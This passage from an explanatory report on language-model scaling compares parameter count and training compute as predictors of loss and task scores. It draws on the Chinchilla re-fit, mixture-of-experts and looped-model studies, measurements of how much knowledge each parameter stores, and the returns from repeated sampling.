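Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the constants for Epoch AI. They reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again:

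| Constant | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Re-fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (125) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The original fitting program stopped too early, as one of the lead DeepMind authors later confirmed. Rounding β to 0.28 also inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The original constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The re-fit gives about 20, which matches DeepMind's other two methods.

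The correction also lowers the estimate of how much compute is needed to reduce loss. With the best split between parameters and data, the reducible loss falls as the 0.18 power of compute instead of the 0.15 power. Halving it takes about 49 times the compute, compared with the 90 times that Fogelson and colleagues calculated.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind tested its result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The re-fitted formula gives

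Gopher: 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 1.9996

Chinchilla: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.031 relative to Gopher's, but its extra data lowers it by 0.057, for a net reduction of 0.026. With the best split between parameters and data, about half of Gopher's compute would have been enough to reach Gopher's loss. The original constants also favour Chinchilla, but by 0.046.

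The same calculation for two other models of the period shows when the proxies fail:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (6ND) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.009 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.000 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.995 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 |

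Parameter count and compute both rank the first three models correctly, because those models trained on similar amounts of data. Parameter count ranks Chinchilla last, although Chinchilla has the lowest predicted loss. Compute puts Chinchilla almost level with Gopher. The 17 percent difference between them is within the uncertainty of the estimates, since DeepMind's own figures for Gopher are 5.8 × 10²³ and 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. But compute wrongly ranks Megatron-Turing NLG above Chinchilla. Of the six possible pairs of models, compute gives the predicted order in five and parameter count in three.

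The measured results agree with the prediction about Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on three of the four common-sense tests for which Hoffmann and colleagues report both models' scores.

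But the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), stored its parameters more precisely during training and had a slightly different tokeniser and data mix. In smaller tests, the changes to the optimiser and precision lowered the loss by themselves. Chinchilla's measured advantage on ordinary web text was 0.024 bits per byte, or about 0.07 in loss at four bytes per token. That is more than the formula predicts, so some of the improvement probably came from these other changes.

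### One compute budget, many model sizes

Suppose that a developer has exactly Chinchilla's compute, 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, and can choose any model size. The re-fitted formula gives these losses:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss | Compute needed for this loss with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 2,000 | 2.031 | 17% |
| 14 billion | 7 trillion | 500 | 2.002 | 40% |
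| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 80 | 1.979 | 83% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.974 | 100% |
| 140 billion | 700 billion | 5 | 1.978 | 86% |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.25 | 1.992 | 53% |
| 700 billion | 140 billion | 0.2 | 2.028 | 19% |

Parameter count alone is almost useless for predicting loss here. The largest model has a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, but their losses are nearly equal.

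Compute is a good measure of capability for models near the middle of the table. Training a model at half or twice the best size wastes less than a fifth of the compute, so total compute overstates useful compute by less than 0.1 orders of magnitude. Training one at a tenth or ten times the best size wastes more than 80 percent, and the overstatement grows to about 0.75 orders of magnitude.

The best size is hard to measure because the curve is flat near its minimum. The original constants give a best size of about 40 billion parameters for this budget, but the loss they imply at 70 billion is only 0.003 higher. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is less sensitive to small counting errors. Schaeffer and colleagues found that DeepMind's published parameter counts differed from the results of a standard formula by up to 15 percent, but correcting them left the ratio at about 20 tokens per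 parameter.

The ends of the table are less reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the formula fitted them badly. Some large models in that group had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models with similar compute. The 700-billion-parameter model might therefore do much worse than the table indicates.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found systematic errors at both extremes in two sets of experiments with 404 and 134 runs. The Chinchilla formula adds the parameter and data terms, so the benefit of extra data doesn't depend on model size. In their data, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k:

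L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. In the smaller set, the average error on three runs much larger than those used for fitting fell from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent, but in the other set it fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. An error of 5 percent in a loss of 2 is 0.1, about four times the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. At the compute levels of frontier models, the two formulas' recommended ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of 100, so the best way to scale parameters and data remains uncertain even though loss may be predictable when they are scaled in a familiar way.

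### Why developers train small models for longer

The compute-optimal ratio minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to process each token, so a smaller model uses less compute whenever it runs. It also needs less memory. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers often trained small models past the most efficient point because of hardware limits.

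With the re-fitted formula, one can calculate what it would take for smaller models to match Chinchilla's loss:

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute | Compute per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 3.3 | 0.29 |
| 14 billion | about 140 trillion | 20 | 0.2 |

The compute columns are relative to Chinchilla. The 35-billion-parameter model takes about 1.8 × 10²³ more FLOP to train but uses 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP per token when in use. Its total compute falls below Chinchilla's after it processes about 2.5 trillion tokens, which a popular service could reach. Below about 11 billion parameters, the formula implies that no amount of data would be enough to match Chinchilla's loss, because the parameter term alone exceeds Chinchilla's reducible loss. The last row is far outside the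 tested range, so its exact figures are unreliable, but the training compute needed to match Chinchilla clearly rises steeply as the model shrinks.

All four models in the table have the same loss, but parameter count would rank the small ones too low and training compute would rank them too high. Some of the extra compute used to train the small models reduced the compute needed to run them instead of lowering their loss.

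If every developer trained past the optimum by the same amount, compute would still track loss well. At 200 tokens per parameter, a model needs about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss as at the best ratio. Since α and β are nearly equal, this factor barely changes with scale, so it shifts the line of loss against log compute sideways and leaves its slope almost unchanged. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) also found that the proportional loss penalty for missing the best ratio seemed to be about the same at different scales.

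In practice, the ratio of training tokens to parameters varies widely. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) lists 2 trillion training tokens for Llama-2-7B, or about 300 per parameter. It lists 3.8 × 10²² FLOP of training compute for Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which implies more than 10 trillion tokens and at least 25,000 per parameter. That model has about a quarter of the parameters of Gemma-2-2B but used 1.6 times as much compute.

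### Data and the best ratio

The formula measures data in tokens, regardless of how much text each token covers. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) varied the amount of text per token and measured data in bytes. At most settings, the best number of bytes per parameter stayed constant as compute grew. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter therefore depends on the tokeniser as well as the model.

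Newer experiments with fixed compute also find an optimal ratio of tokens to parameters for other kinds of data, but it is not always the same ratio. In *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026), the best number of tokens per parameter fell as compute increased for four ways of writing molecules as text. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) reports the same trend for diffusion speech models, whereas earlier work on speech models that predict one token at a time found the opposite. At 10²¹ FLOP, the best ratio was 245 speech tokens per parameter, roughly equivalent to 12 text tokens.

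Architecture can also change the ratio. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) covers networks that communicate in discrete pulses, somewhat as neurons do. The researchers fitted a curve to runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and used it to predict a loss of 2.74 for a model trained with ten times as much compute. The measured loss was 2.76. This supports using compute to forecast loss within one architecture, but the model had only about three training tokens per parameter.

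Data quality can matter more than compute or parameter count on a particular task. In *Neurograf v1*, Rotaru (2026) trained five models with 160 million to 6 billion parameters on the same 131 billion tokens, almost all of them Romanian. On quiz questions about Romania, the largest scored 69.9 percent, while RoLlama2-7B, a Romanian adaptation of Llama 2, scored 53.1 percent. By the 6ND formula, the largest Neurograf model used about 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, one-sixteenth of the compute for the original Llama-2-7B. Rotaru warns that this isn't a controlled comparison, but the data plausibly had a large effect, because most of Llama's training taught it little about Romania.

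Better data may also change the best way to split compute between parameters and data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work from DeepSeek in which higher-quality data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter. This would make the optimal model larger for a given amount of compute.

Repeating data adds compute without adding new text. Hoffmann and colleagues limit their results to training that makes less than one full pass over the data, so the formula could overstate the benefit of repetition. Rotaru repeated Romanian Wikipedia ten times and some legal and parliamentary texts three times, and reports that repeating such small sources had limited effect. This is weak evidence about repetition in general, because ten passes raised Wikipedia's share of the training mix only from 0.03 to 0.3 percent. A shortage of data more clearly limited the benefit of size in Allie, the chess model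 that went through its games about 40 times.

### From loss to task scores

Loss on one kind of text usually predicts loss on another. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text that differed from the training data. As loss on the original kind of text fell, loss on these other texts also fell, remaining higher by a roughly constant amount. The pattern is less regular when models train on different data. Jurassic-1, which has 178 billion parameters and used about half of Chinchilla's training compute, had a lower loss than Chinchilla on the Pile's mathematics problems and technical chat logs.

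Task scores follow loss less evenly. By the re-fitted formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 14 percent lower than Gopher's. Its average score rose by 7.6 points on MMLU and by 10.7 on BIG-bench, a varied set of 62 tasks. But its gains on individual tests ranged widely:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
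| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods), no examples | 29.5% | 43.6% |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. In this comparison, the average over many tasks improved as loss fell, but a forecast for one subject could have wrongly predicted an improvement. Even the average was hard to forecast. A group of 73 forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 percent, but Chinchilla passed that score in March 2022.

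Montgomery and colleagues predict task scores, rather than loss, from training compute and prompt length. They fitted curves to versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation, with average errors of 1.0, 3.7 and 0.7 points respectively on a 100-point scale. These small errors are not strong evidence about compute, because the two base models differ in compute by only a factor of two and most of the variation came from prompt length.

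Their test on five other models, with compute from 2.4 × 10²² to 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is more informative. Of the 15 predictions, 13 were within 7 points. The average error was about 4 points in arithmetic and translation and 9 in common-sense reasoning. The largest miss was for Gemma-2-2B, which scored 26 points higher in common-sense reasoning than predicted from its compute.

Training compute ranks Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B in the wrong order, while parameter count ranks them correctly. Adding the errors back to the fitted curve implies common-sense scores of roughly 64 percent for Gemma and 44 percent for Qwen, although Qwen used more training compute. Qwen was trained on so many tokens per parameter that its small size may have limited how much it gained from the extra compute. But the two developers also used different data and training methods, so the comparison cannot show how much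 of the gap is due to size.

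## Training experiments that vary parameters and compute separately

A developer who trains all the models in a comparison can keep their data and methods the same, but adding parameters to a dense model still increases the compute used per token. A mixture-of-experts model can gain parameters without using more compute per token, and a looped model can use more compute per token with the same number of parameters.

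### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with several networks of the same shape, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe the usual method, top-k routing. The router multiplies the vector that represents the token by a learned matrix, which gives a score s for each expert. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1:

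weight of expert i = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(sⱼ) over the k chosen experts)

If k is 2 and the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Only these two experts process the token, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs. Developers train the router along with the rest of the model. It could end up sending almost every token to the same few experts, so they add a penalty for uneven use.

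Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, trained a series of models with 1.0 billion active parameters each. The smallest was dense, and the largest had 10.5 billion parameters in total, with 16 times as many experts as each token used. All tokens share the attention and vocabulary parameters, so the total grew less than 16-fold. Every model uses about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, because only the active parameters are involved in processing each token.

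*Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a formula for how many experts a computer must read from memory to process a batch of b tokens: n × (1 − (1 − 1/s)^b), where n is the number of experts and 1/s is the share that each token uses. With 64 experts and two in use per token, a batch of 32 tokens requires reading about 41 experts on average. FLOP counts include only the experts each token uses, so they understate the resources needed to run a sparse model.

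### Loss at equal training compute

An early systematic study, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022), compared models mainly by their loss on held-out text. Sparse models generally beat dense ones with the same compute per token, but the advantage shrank as the underlying model grew. Ludziejewski and colleagues later attributed the shrinkage partly to the study's set-up, which trained every model on the same number of tokens and kept the size of the experts constant. When they varied both, sparse models stayed ahead at every compute budget.

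Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, looked for the best sparsity, which they define as the share of experts that a token doesn't use. They trained models of many sizes and sparsities, using several fixed amounts of compute, and fitted a surface to the losses. At every amount of compute, loss fell as sparsity rose. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters. A model with fewer active parameters can train on more text with the same compute.

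This result assumes that memory is not a constraint. If the total parameter count is fixed, greater sparsity means fewer active parameters, and beyond some point the loss rises again. The optimal model goes from fairly dense to very sparse as the fixed total grows relative to the training budget. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) repeated the experiment with five budgets and a slightly different definition of sparsity, and again found that sparser models had larger optimal total parameter counts, smaller optimal active counts and lower losses.

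The number of active parameters can change even when total parameters and the share of experts used per token stay the same. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) shows that adding experts under these conditions leaves fewer parameters for attention, which every token uses, so both active parameters and performance fall.

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ substantially in loss because one has more total parameters.

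### Recall and reasoning as experts are added

Loss combines many skills, and adding experts may not improve them all equally. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) tested recall and reasoning separately, starting with two artificial tasks. To test recall, they trained models on phone books of 100,000 to 3 million made-up names and numbers, then recorded the largest book for which each model reproduced at least 90 percent of the requested numbers. To test reasoning, they trained models on a million graphs (sets of points joined by lines), then asked for the shortest path between two points in new 50-point graphs.

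The size of the phone book a model could memorize increased with its total parameters. Sparse models matched dense models with the same total number of parameters, even when each token used only two of 64 experts, and one sparse model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. Accuracy at finding shortest paths increased with active parameters instead, and adding experts helped little.

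They also proved a version of this difference for single-layer models. To determine whether a path of two lines joins two points in a graph, the attention part must compress information about the graph into a vector whose length is the model's width. If the width is too small, the vector loses necessary information before it reaches the experts, so no number of experts can solve the problem. Memorising n arbitrary labels requires about n total parameters in either kind of model. All of them are active in a dense model, but a sparse model of width m needs only about √(nm) active parameters. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The graph proof doesn't extend to deep models, which can collect information over several layers.

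The researchers then trained models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. On TriviaQA and other tests of factual knowledge, scores depended on total parameters, almost regardless of how many were active. On common-sense and mathematics tests, sparse models scored below dense models with the same total. The dense models used more compute per token, so this result shows that compute matters for these tasks, but it does not rule out a benefit from adding experts. The gap between accuracy on mathematics problems from the training data and accuracy on similar new ones was also larger for the sparse models, which suggests that they had memorised more of their training data.

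These findings suggest that how many facts a model stores may depend on its total parameters, while how well it does multi-step reasoning may depend on compute. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from dense models. It varied the split between parameters and data within a fixed training budget, and found that the best split for factual questions used a larger model, while the best split for code used more data.

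To test how far adding experts improves reasoning, Nakamura and colleagues trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which each token used 2 to 16. All the models were trained on the same 125 billion tokens. With active parameters fixed, more experts always lowered the training loss and raised scores on TriviaQA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores rose at first and then fell. Scores on two programming tests also rose and then fell in a separate set of models trained mostly on code.

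GSM8K performance peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters for the 125 billion tokens used. One likely reason for the decline beyond that point is a shortage of data for each expert. If each token uses two of eight experts, the average expert processes 31 billion tokens, but if each token uses two of 256, the average expert processes only one billion. An expert may store facts from one billion tokens without learning procedures that work on new problems. If this explanation is right, a larger dataset could reverse the decline. Nakamura and colleagues accept that more data might favour sparser models even for reasoning.

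Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts, and therefore more compute, per token also scored higher on mathematics. Using more experts only after training gave no lasting benefit, so the extra compute helps only if the model is trained with it. Reinforcement learning and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised GSM8K scores, but neither removed the decline at high sparsity. The decline also persisted when the researchers left GSM8K problems and imitations of them out of the original training data, although the pattern after reinforcement learning changed somewhat.

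### Looped models

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, applies the same layers several times to each token. In the common design, the first and last few layers run once and a block in the middle repeats, taking its own output as its next input. With R passes through the block, the compute per token is the same as for an ordinary model with

N + (R − 1) × N_loop

parameters, where N is the number of active parameters and N_loop the number in the repeated block. A dense model with 1.0 billion parameters, 0.7 billion of them in the block, uses the compute of a 3.1-billion-parameter model when it makes four passes, but stores no more than before. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that the number of passes can also rise after training, without making the model's written output any longer.

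Looping layers might be expected to help with reasoning because many problems can be solved by repeating one step. Adding two long numbers, for example, means repeatedly adding digits and carrying. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues showed in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) that a model with k layers looped L times nearly matched an ordinary model with k × L different layers on addition, following chains of references and artificial mathematics problems. The two models use about the same compute, but the looped one has roughly 1/L of the parameters. Looped language models were also competitive on many reasoning tests, but memorisation followed a different pattern.

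In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a larger looped model and found that running more passes after training greatly improved its performance on reasoning tasks. They call it a proof of concept because they trained only one model at that scale.

A looped model uses more compute than an ordinary model of the same size, so outperforming that model is a weak test of looping. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) argues that looping must also improve results at equal training compute, and reports that it does so only with the right balance of passes, width and depth. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) measure the value of repetition with an exponent φ, treating r passes through a block as multiplying its parameters by r^φ. A repeated layer is as good as a new one if φ = 1 and adds nothing if φ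 = 0.

Chen and colleagues found that the benefit of additional passes levels off, whereas a power of r grows without limit. They fitted three formulas to models with up to eight passes and used them to predict the loss with 16. For dense models, the prediction error was 0.257 if each pass counted as a new set of parameters, 0.031 with a power law and 0.009 with a formula that caps the benefit. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) also caps the benefit in its scaling law for looped models.

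The fitted constants allow a rough comparison of added parameters with added compute. In a dense model, the second pass is worth about 19 percent of the block's parameters, though it costs as much compute as a whole new block. All further passes together bring the total to at most 37 percent. For the model with 1.0 billion active parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the constants give these losses:

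| Change to the dense model | Total parameters | Relative compute per token | Calculated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 billion | 1 | 2.20 |
| Eight passes through the block | 1.0 billion | about 6 | 2.16 |
| 16 times as many experts as each token uses | 10.5 billion | 1 | 1.96 |

Increasing stored parameters tenfold without adding compute lowers loss far more than increasing compute sixfold without adding parameters.

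Sparse models gain more from looping than dense ones, because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass. In a model with eight times as many experts as each token uses per pass, a token went through about 1.7 times as many different experts in eight passes as in one. The best design therefore depends on memory as well as compute. For one training budget, the fitted law predicts that two passes are best if the parameters must fit in 3 gigabytes, but that one pass is best if 10 gigabytes are available.

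### Looping tested on facts and reasoning

The picture changes on reasoning tests. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 2.9 billion total parameters and a looped one with 1.3 billion, using about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP for each. They then tested the looped model with different numbers of passes:

| Model | Passes | Relative inference compute | GSM8K | BBH | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
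|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 billion | 1 | 1.0 | 42.9 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 13.8 |
| 1.3 billion, looped | 1 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 18.6 | 18.2 | 5.7 |
| 1.3 billion, looped | 2 | 0.8 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 24.1 | 8.3 |
| 1.3 billion, looped | 3 | 1.1 | 41.0 | 30.1 | 25.6 | 8.9 |
| 1.3 billion, looped | 4 | 1.5 | 41.5 | 31.5 | 27.1 | 9.8 |
| 1.3 billion, looped | 5 | 1.8 | 41.2 | 31.8 | 27.0 | 9.9 |

GSM8K and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-bench) test reasoning, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions test factual recall. Increasing the number of passes from one to four closed 96 percent of the gap to the larger model on GSM8K but only 41 percent on TriviaQA. This difference is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the five looped rows come from one model with the same parameters and training.

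The comparison with the larger model is harder to interpret because that model trained on about 6 trillion tokens and the looped model on about 3 trillion. The looped model therefore encountered many facts less often, and it also had fewer parameters to store them. The looped model's single-pass scores may also understate what an ordinary model of its size could do, since its training was designed for several passes. Its GSM8K score stopped rising after three passes, so adding inference compute at fixed parameters eventually stops helping with reasoning too.

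Extra training compute also involves a trade-off between more passes and more data. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, held parameters fixed and found that the best number of passes and the best number of tokens both grew as power laws of training compute, so using all the extra compute for data would have produced a worse model. They also found that the benefit of adding passes after training levelled off.

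### Parallel streams

A model can also reuse its parameters through parallel scaling, or ParScale, in which it processes several versions of the same input in parallel streams and combines their predictions. *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025) derives a scaling law for this design and tests it on models trained on 42 billion tokens. The benefit depends on how independent the streams' errors are, and there is none if all streams make the same mistakes. The paper concludes that adding streams has an effect similar to adding parameters.

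However, matching a modest increase in parameters this way takes much more compute. *EvoDuet* (2026), a study of AI systems that write programs for scientific problems, includes a program that fits the ParScale results closely by multiplying the parameter count by 1 + 0.4 × log₂(streams). By this formula, eight streams would be equivalent to 2.2 times the parameters, but would use about eight times the compute per token. A machine-written fit is weak evidence for the exact formula, but if the relationship is logarithmic, each doubling of the streams adds the same amount to the multiplier.

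### How many facts a parameter stores

If recall follows total parameters, each parameter should hold a roughly constant amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this amount in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained models on randomly generated facts, because the information in such facts can be calculated exactly. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses the same method, with biographies that each contain about 47.6 bits besides the person's name. Dividing the number of bits a model can reproduce by its parameter count gives its storage per parameter.

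Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models can store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that limit, a model with a billion parameters could store about 42 million of the synthetic biographies used in their experiments. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) summarises the conditions that affect this limit. Models reach 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Storing each parameter in 8 bits of memory hardly reduces capacity, whereas storing it in 4 bits reduces capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts, capacity per total parameter was only 1.3 times lower than in a dense model, although each token used 8.8 percent of the parameters. That is about 17 bits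 per active parameter, so an estimate of 2 bits per active parameter would understate the model's capacity almost ninefold.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters on random data and estimated a different capacity, 3.6 bits per parameter. This may not conflict with the earlier figure, because reproducing random sequences is a different task from answering questions about facts. In an earlier study, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), a model with 55 million parameters stored one million facts with 80 percent accuracy, and a model with 160 million parameters stored seven million. The study describes the growth as linear, but in these two results the larger model stored more than twice as many facts per parameter.

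Reaching a model's storage limit also takes compute. With parameters fixed, showing the facts ten times as often doubled what the model stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Most facts in ordinary training text appear far fewer than 1,000 times, so a real model's factual knowledge depends on its training data and compute as well as its size.

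### Results that do not fit the hypothesis

Chen and colleagues found that, at the same training compute of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, sparse models with 0.3 billion active parameters beat a dense model with 1.0 billion on reasoning tests and on the overall average. This conflicts with the simple form of the hypothesis, which predicts that added experts should not help reasoning. It is compatible with the peak that Nakamura and colleagues found, because the sparse models were still in the range where Nakamura's models gained from more experts. By the 6ND formula, they trained on about 280 billion tokens or more, which is over 100 per total parameter even for the sparsest.

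*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), a paper from DeepSeek, describes a design that divides a fixed total of parameters between experts and a lookup table, from which the model retrieves stored vectors for short sequences of tokens. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the table raised scores by 5.0 points on BBH, a reasoning test, and by 3.7 on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 3.4 on MMLU and 1.8 on a harder version of MMLU, which both depend more on knowledge. It is unclear why a lookup table would help with more than facts, but retrieving common facts from it may leave more of the network free for other work. The way a model stores information can therefore affect its reasoning even when its total parameter count stays the same.

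Studies that compare sparse and dense models at equal loss have also produced different results. Jelassi and colleagues found that sparse models recalled facts better than dense models and reasoned roughly as well. Abnar and colleagues found no difference on world knowledge and most other tests, but sparse models did worse on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. They suggest that this may be because sparse models use less compute per token. Asking models to write out their reasoning helped sparse models more than dense models, which supports this explanation without proving it.

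Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers classify the tests. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag as a test of common-sense reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as a test of memorisation. In the Jelassi study, sparse models did worse on common-sense tests than dense models with the same total number of parameters. In the Nakamura study, HellaSwag scores improved steadily as experts were added. The phone book and graph problems avoid this ambiguity, but they are much simpler than real tasks.

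*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones when training repeats the same text, so their advantage may shrink where new text is scarce.

A narrower version of the hypothesis fits most of these results. Factual recall increases with total parameters if the facts appear often enough in the training data. Reasoning improves with compute per token, up to a limit, and with total parameters if there is enough training data per parameter.

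| Design | Held fixed | Effect on recall | Effect on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| More experts, artificial tasks (Jelassi and colleagues) | Active parameters | Rises with total parameters | Little gain |
| More experts, 125 billion tokens (Nakamura and colleagues) | Active parameters and data | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls |
| More experts, up to 500 billion tokens (Chen and colleagues) | Training compute | Included in an average that rose | Rises |
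| 32 experts, artificial facts (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Total parameters | Capacity 1.3 times lower, with 8.8% active | Not tested |
| Lookup table in place of some experts (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*) | Total parameters | MMLU up 3.4 points | BBH up 5.0 points |
| One to four passes through a looped model (Chen and colleagues) | Parameters and training | TriviaQA from 18.2 to 27.1 | GSM8K from 10.5 to 41.5 |
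| Looped model against one twice its size (Chen and colleagues) | Training compute | Clearly lower | About equal with four passes |

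## Experiments with compute spent after pre-training

A looped model spends more compute on each token, but developers more often spend extra compute by having a finished model write more tokens or by training it further after pre-training. Altman's claim covers both of these methods, and neither changes the parameter count or the pre-training compute.

### Three ways to spend the compute

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the compute it uses grows at least in proportion to the length of those steps. Many models have an effort setting that controls roughly how much they reason.

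A model can also make many separate attempts at a problem and submit one of them. An automatic check can choose the attempt, for example by running a program's tests. Without such a check, the system can take the most common answer or have another model score the attempts. Making k attempts takes k times as much compute as making one. Unlike later steps in a chain of reasoning, separate attempts cannot use or correct earlier work.

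In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each training problem and a program scores them. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Each token takes about 2 operations per active parameter to generate and 6 to learn from, for a total of 8. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters makes 16 attempts of 5,000 tokens at each of a million problems. That takes about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, or 1 percent of the compute for pre-training the same model on 10 trillion tokens. The share can be much larger. For R1, DeepSeek used roughly 20 percent as much compute after pre-training as during it. Developers do this training once, while long reasoning and repeated attempts add compute to every answer.

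### The repeated-sampling curve

Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table gives this chance for a test on which every problem has p = 1 percent, and for a mixed test on which a third of the problems have p = 10 percent, a third 1 percent and a third 0.1 percent:

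| Attempts | All problems at 1% | Mixed problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 25% |
| 100 | 63% | 58% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 88% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

On a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, the curve for identical problems starts flat, rises steeply between about 20 and 160 attempts, and flattens again near 100 percent. Between 20 and 80 percent, it stays within about five points of a straight line. The curve for mixed problems is straighter and rises over a wider range of attempts because it averages several S-curves centred on different numbers of attempts. It rises 32 points from 10 to 100 attempts and 30 points from 100 to 1,000.

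The returns look different when measured in nines of reliability, where each additional nine means a tenfold lower chance of failure. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, each further attempt multiplies the chance that all of them fail by 1 − p. Each additional nine therefore takes the same number of attempts, about 229 if p is 1 percent. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that in pre-training, each additional nine requires about three million times as much compute.

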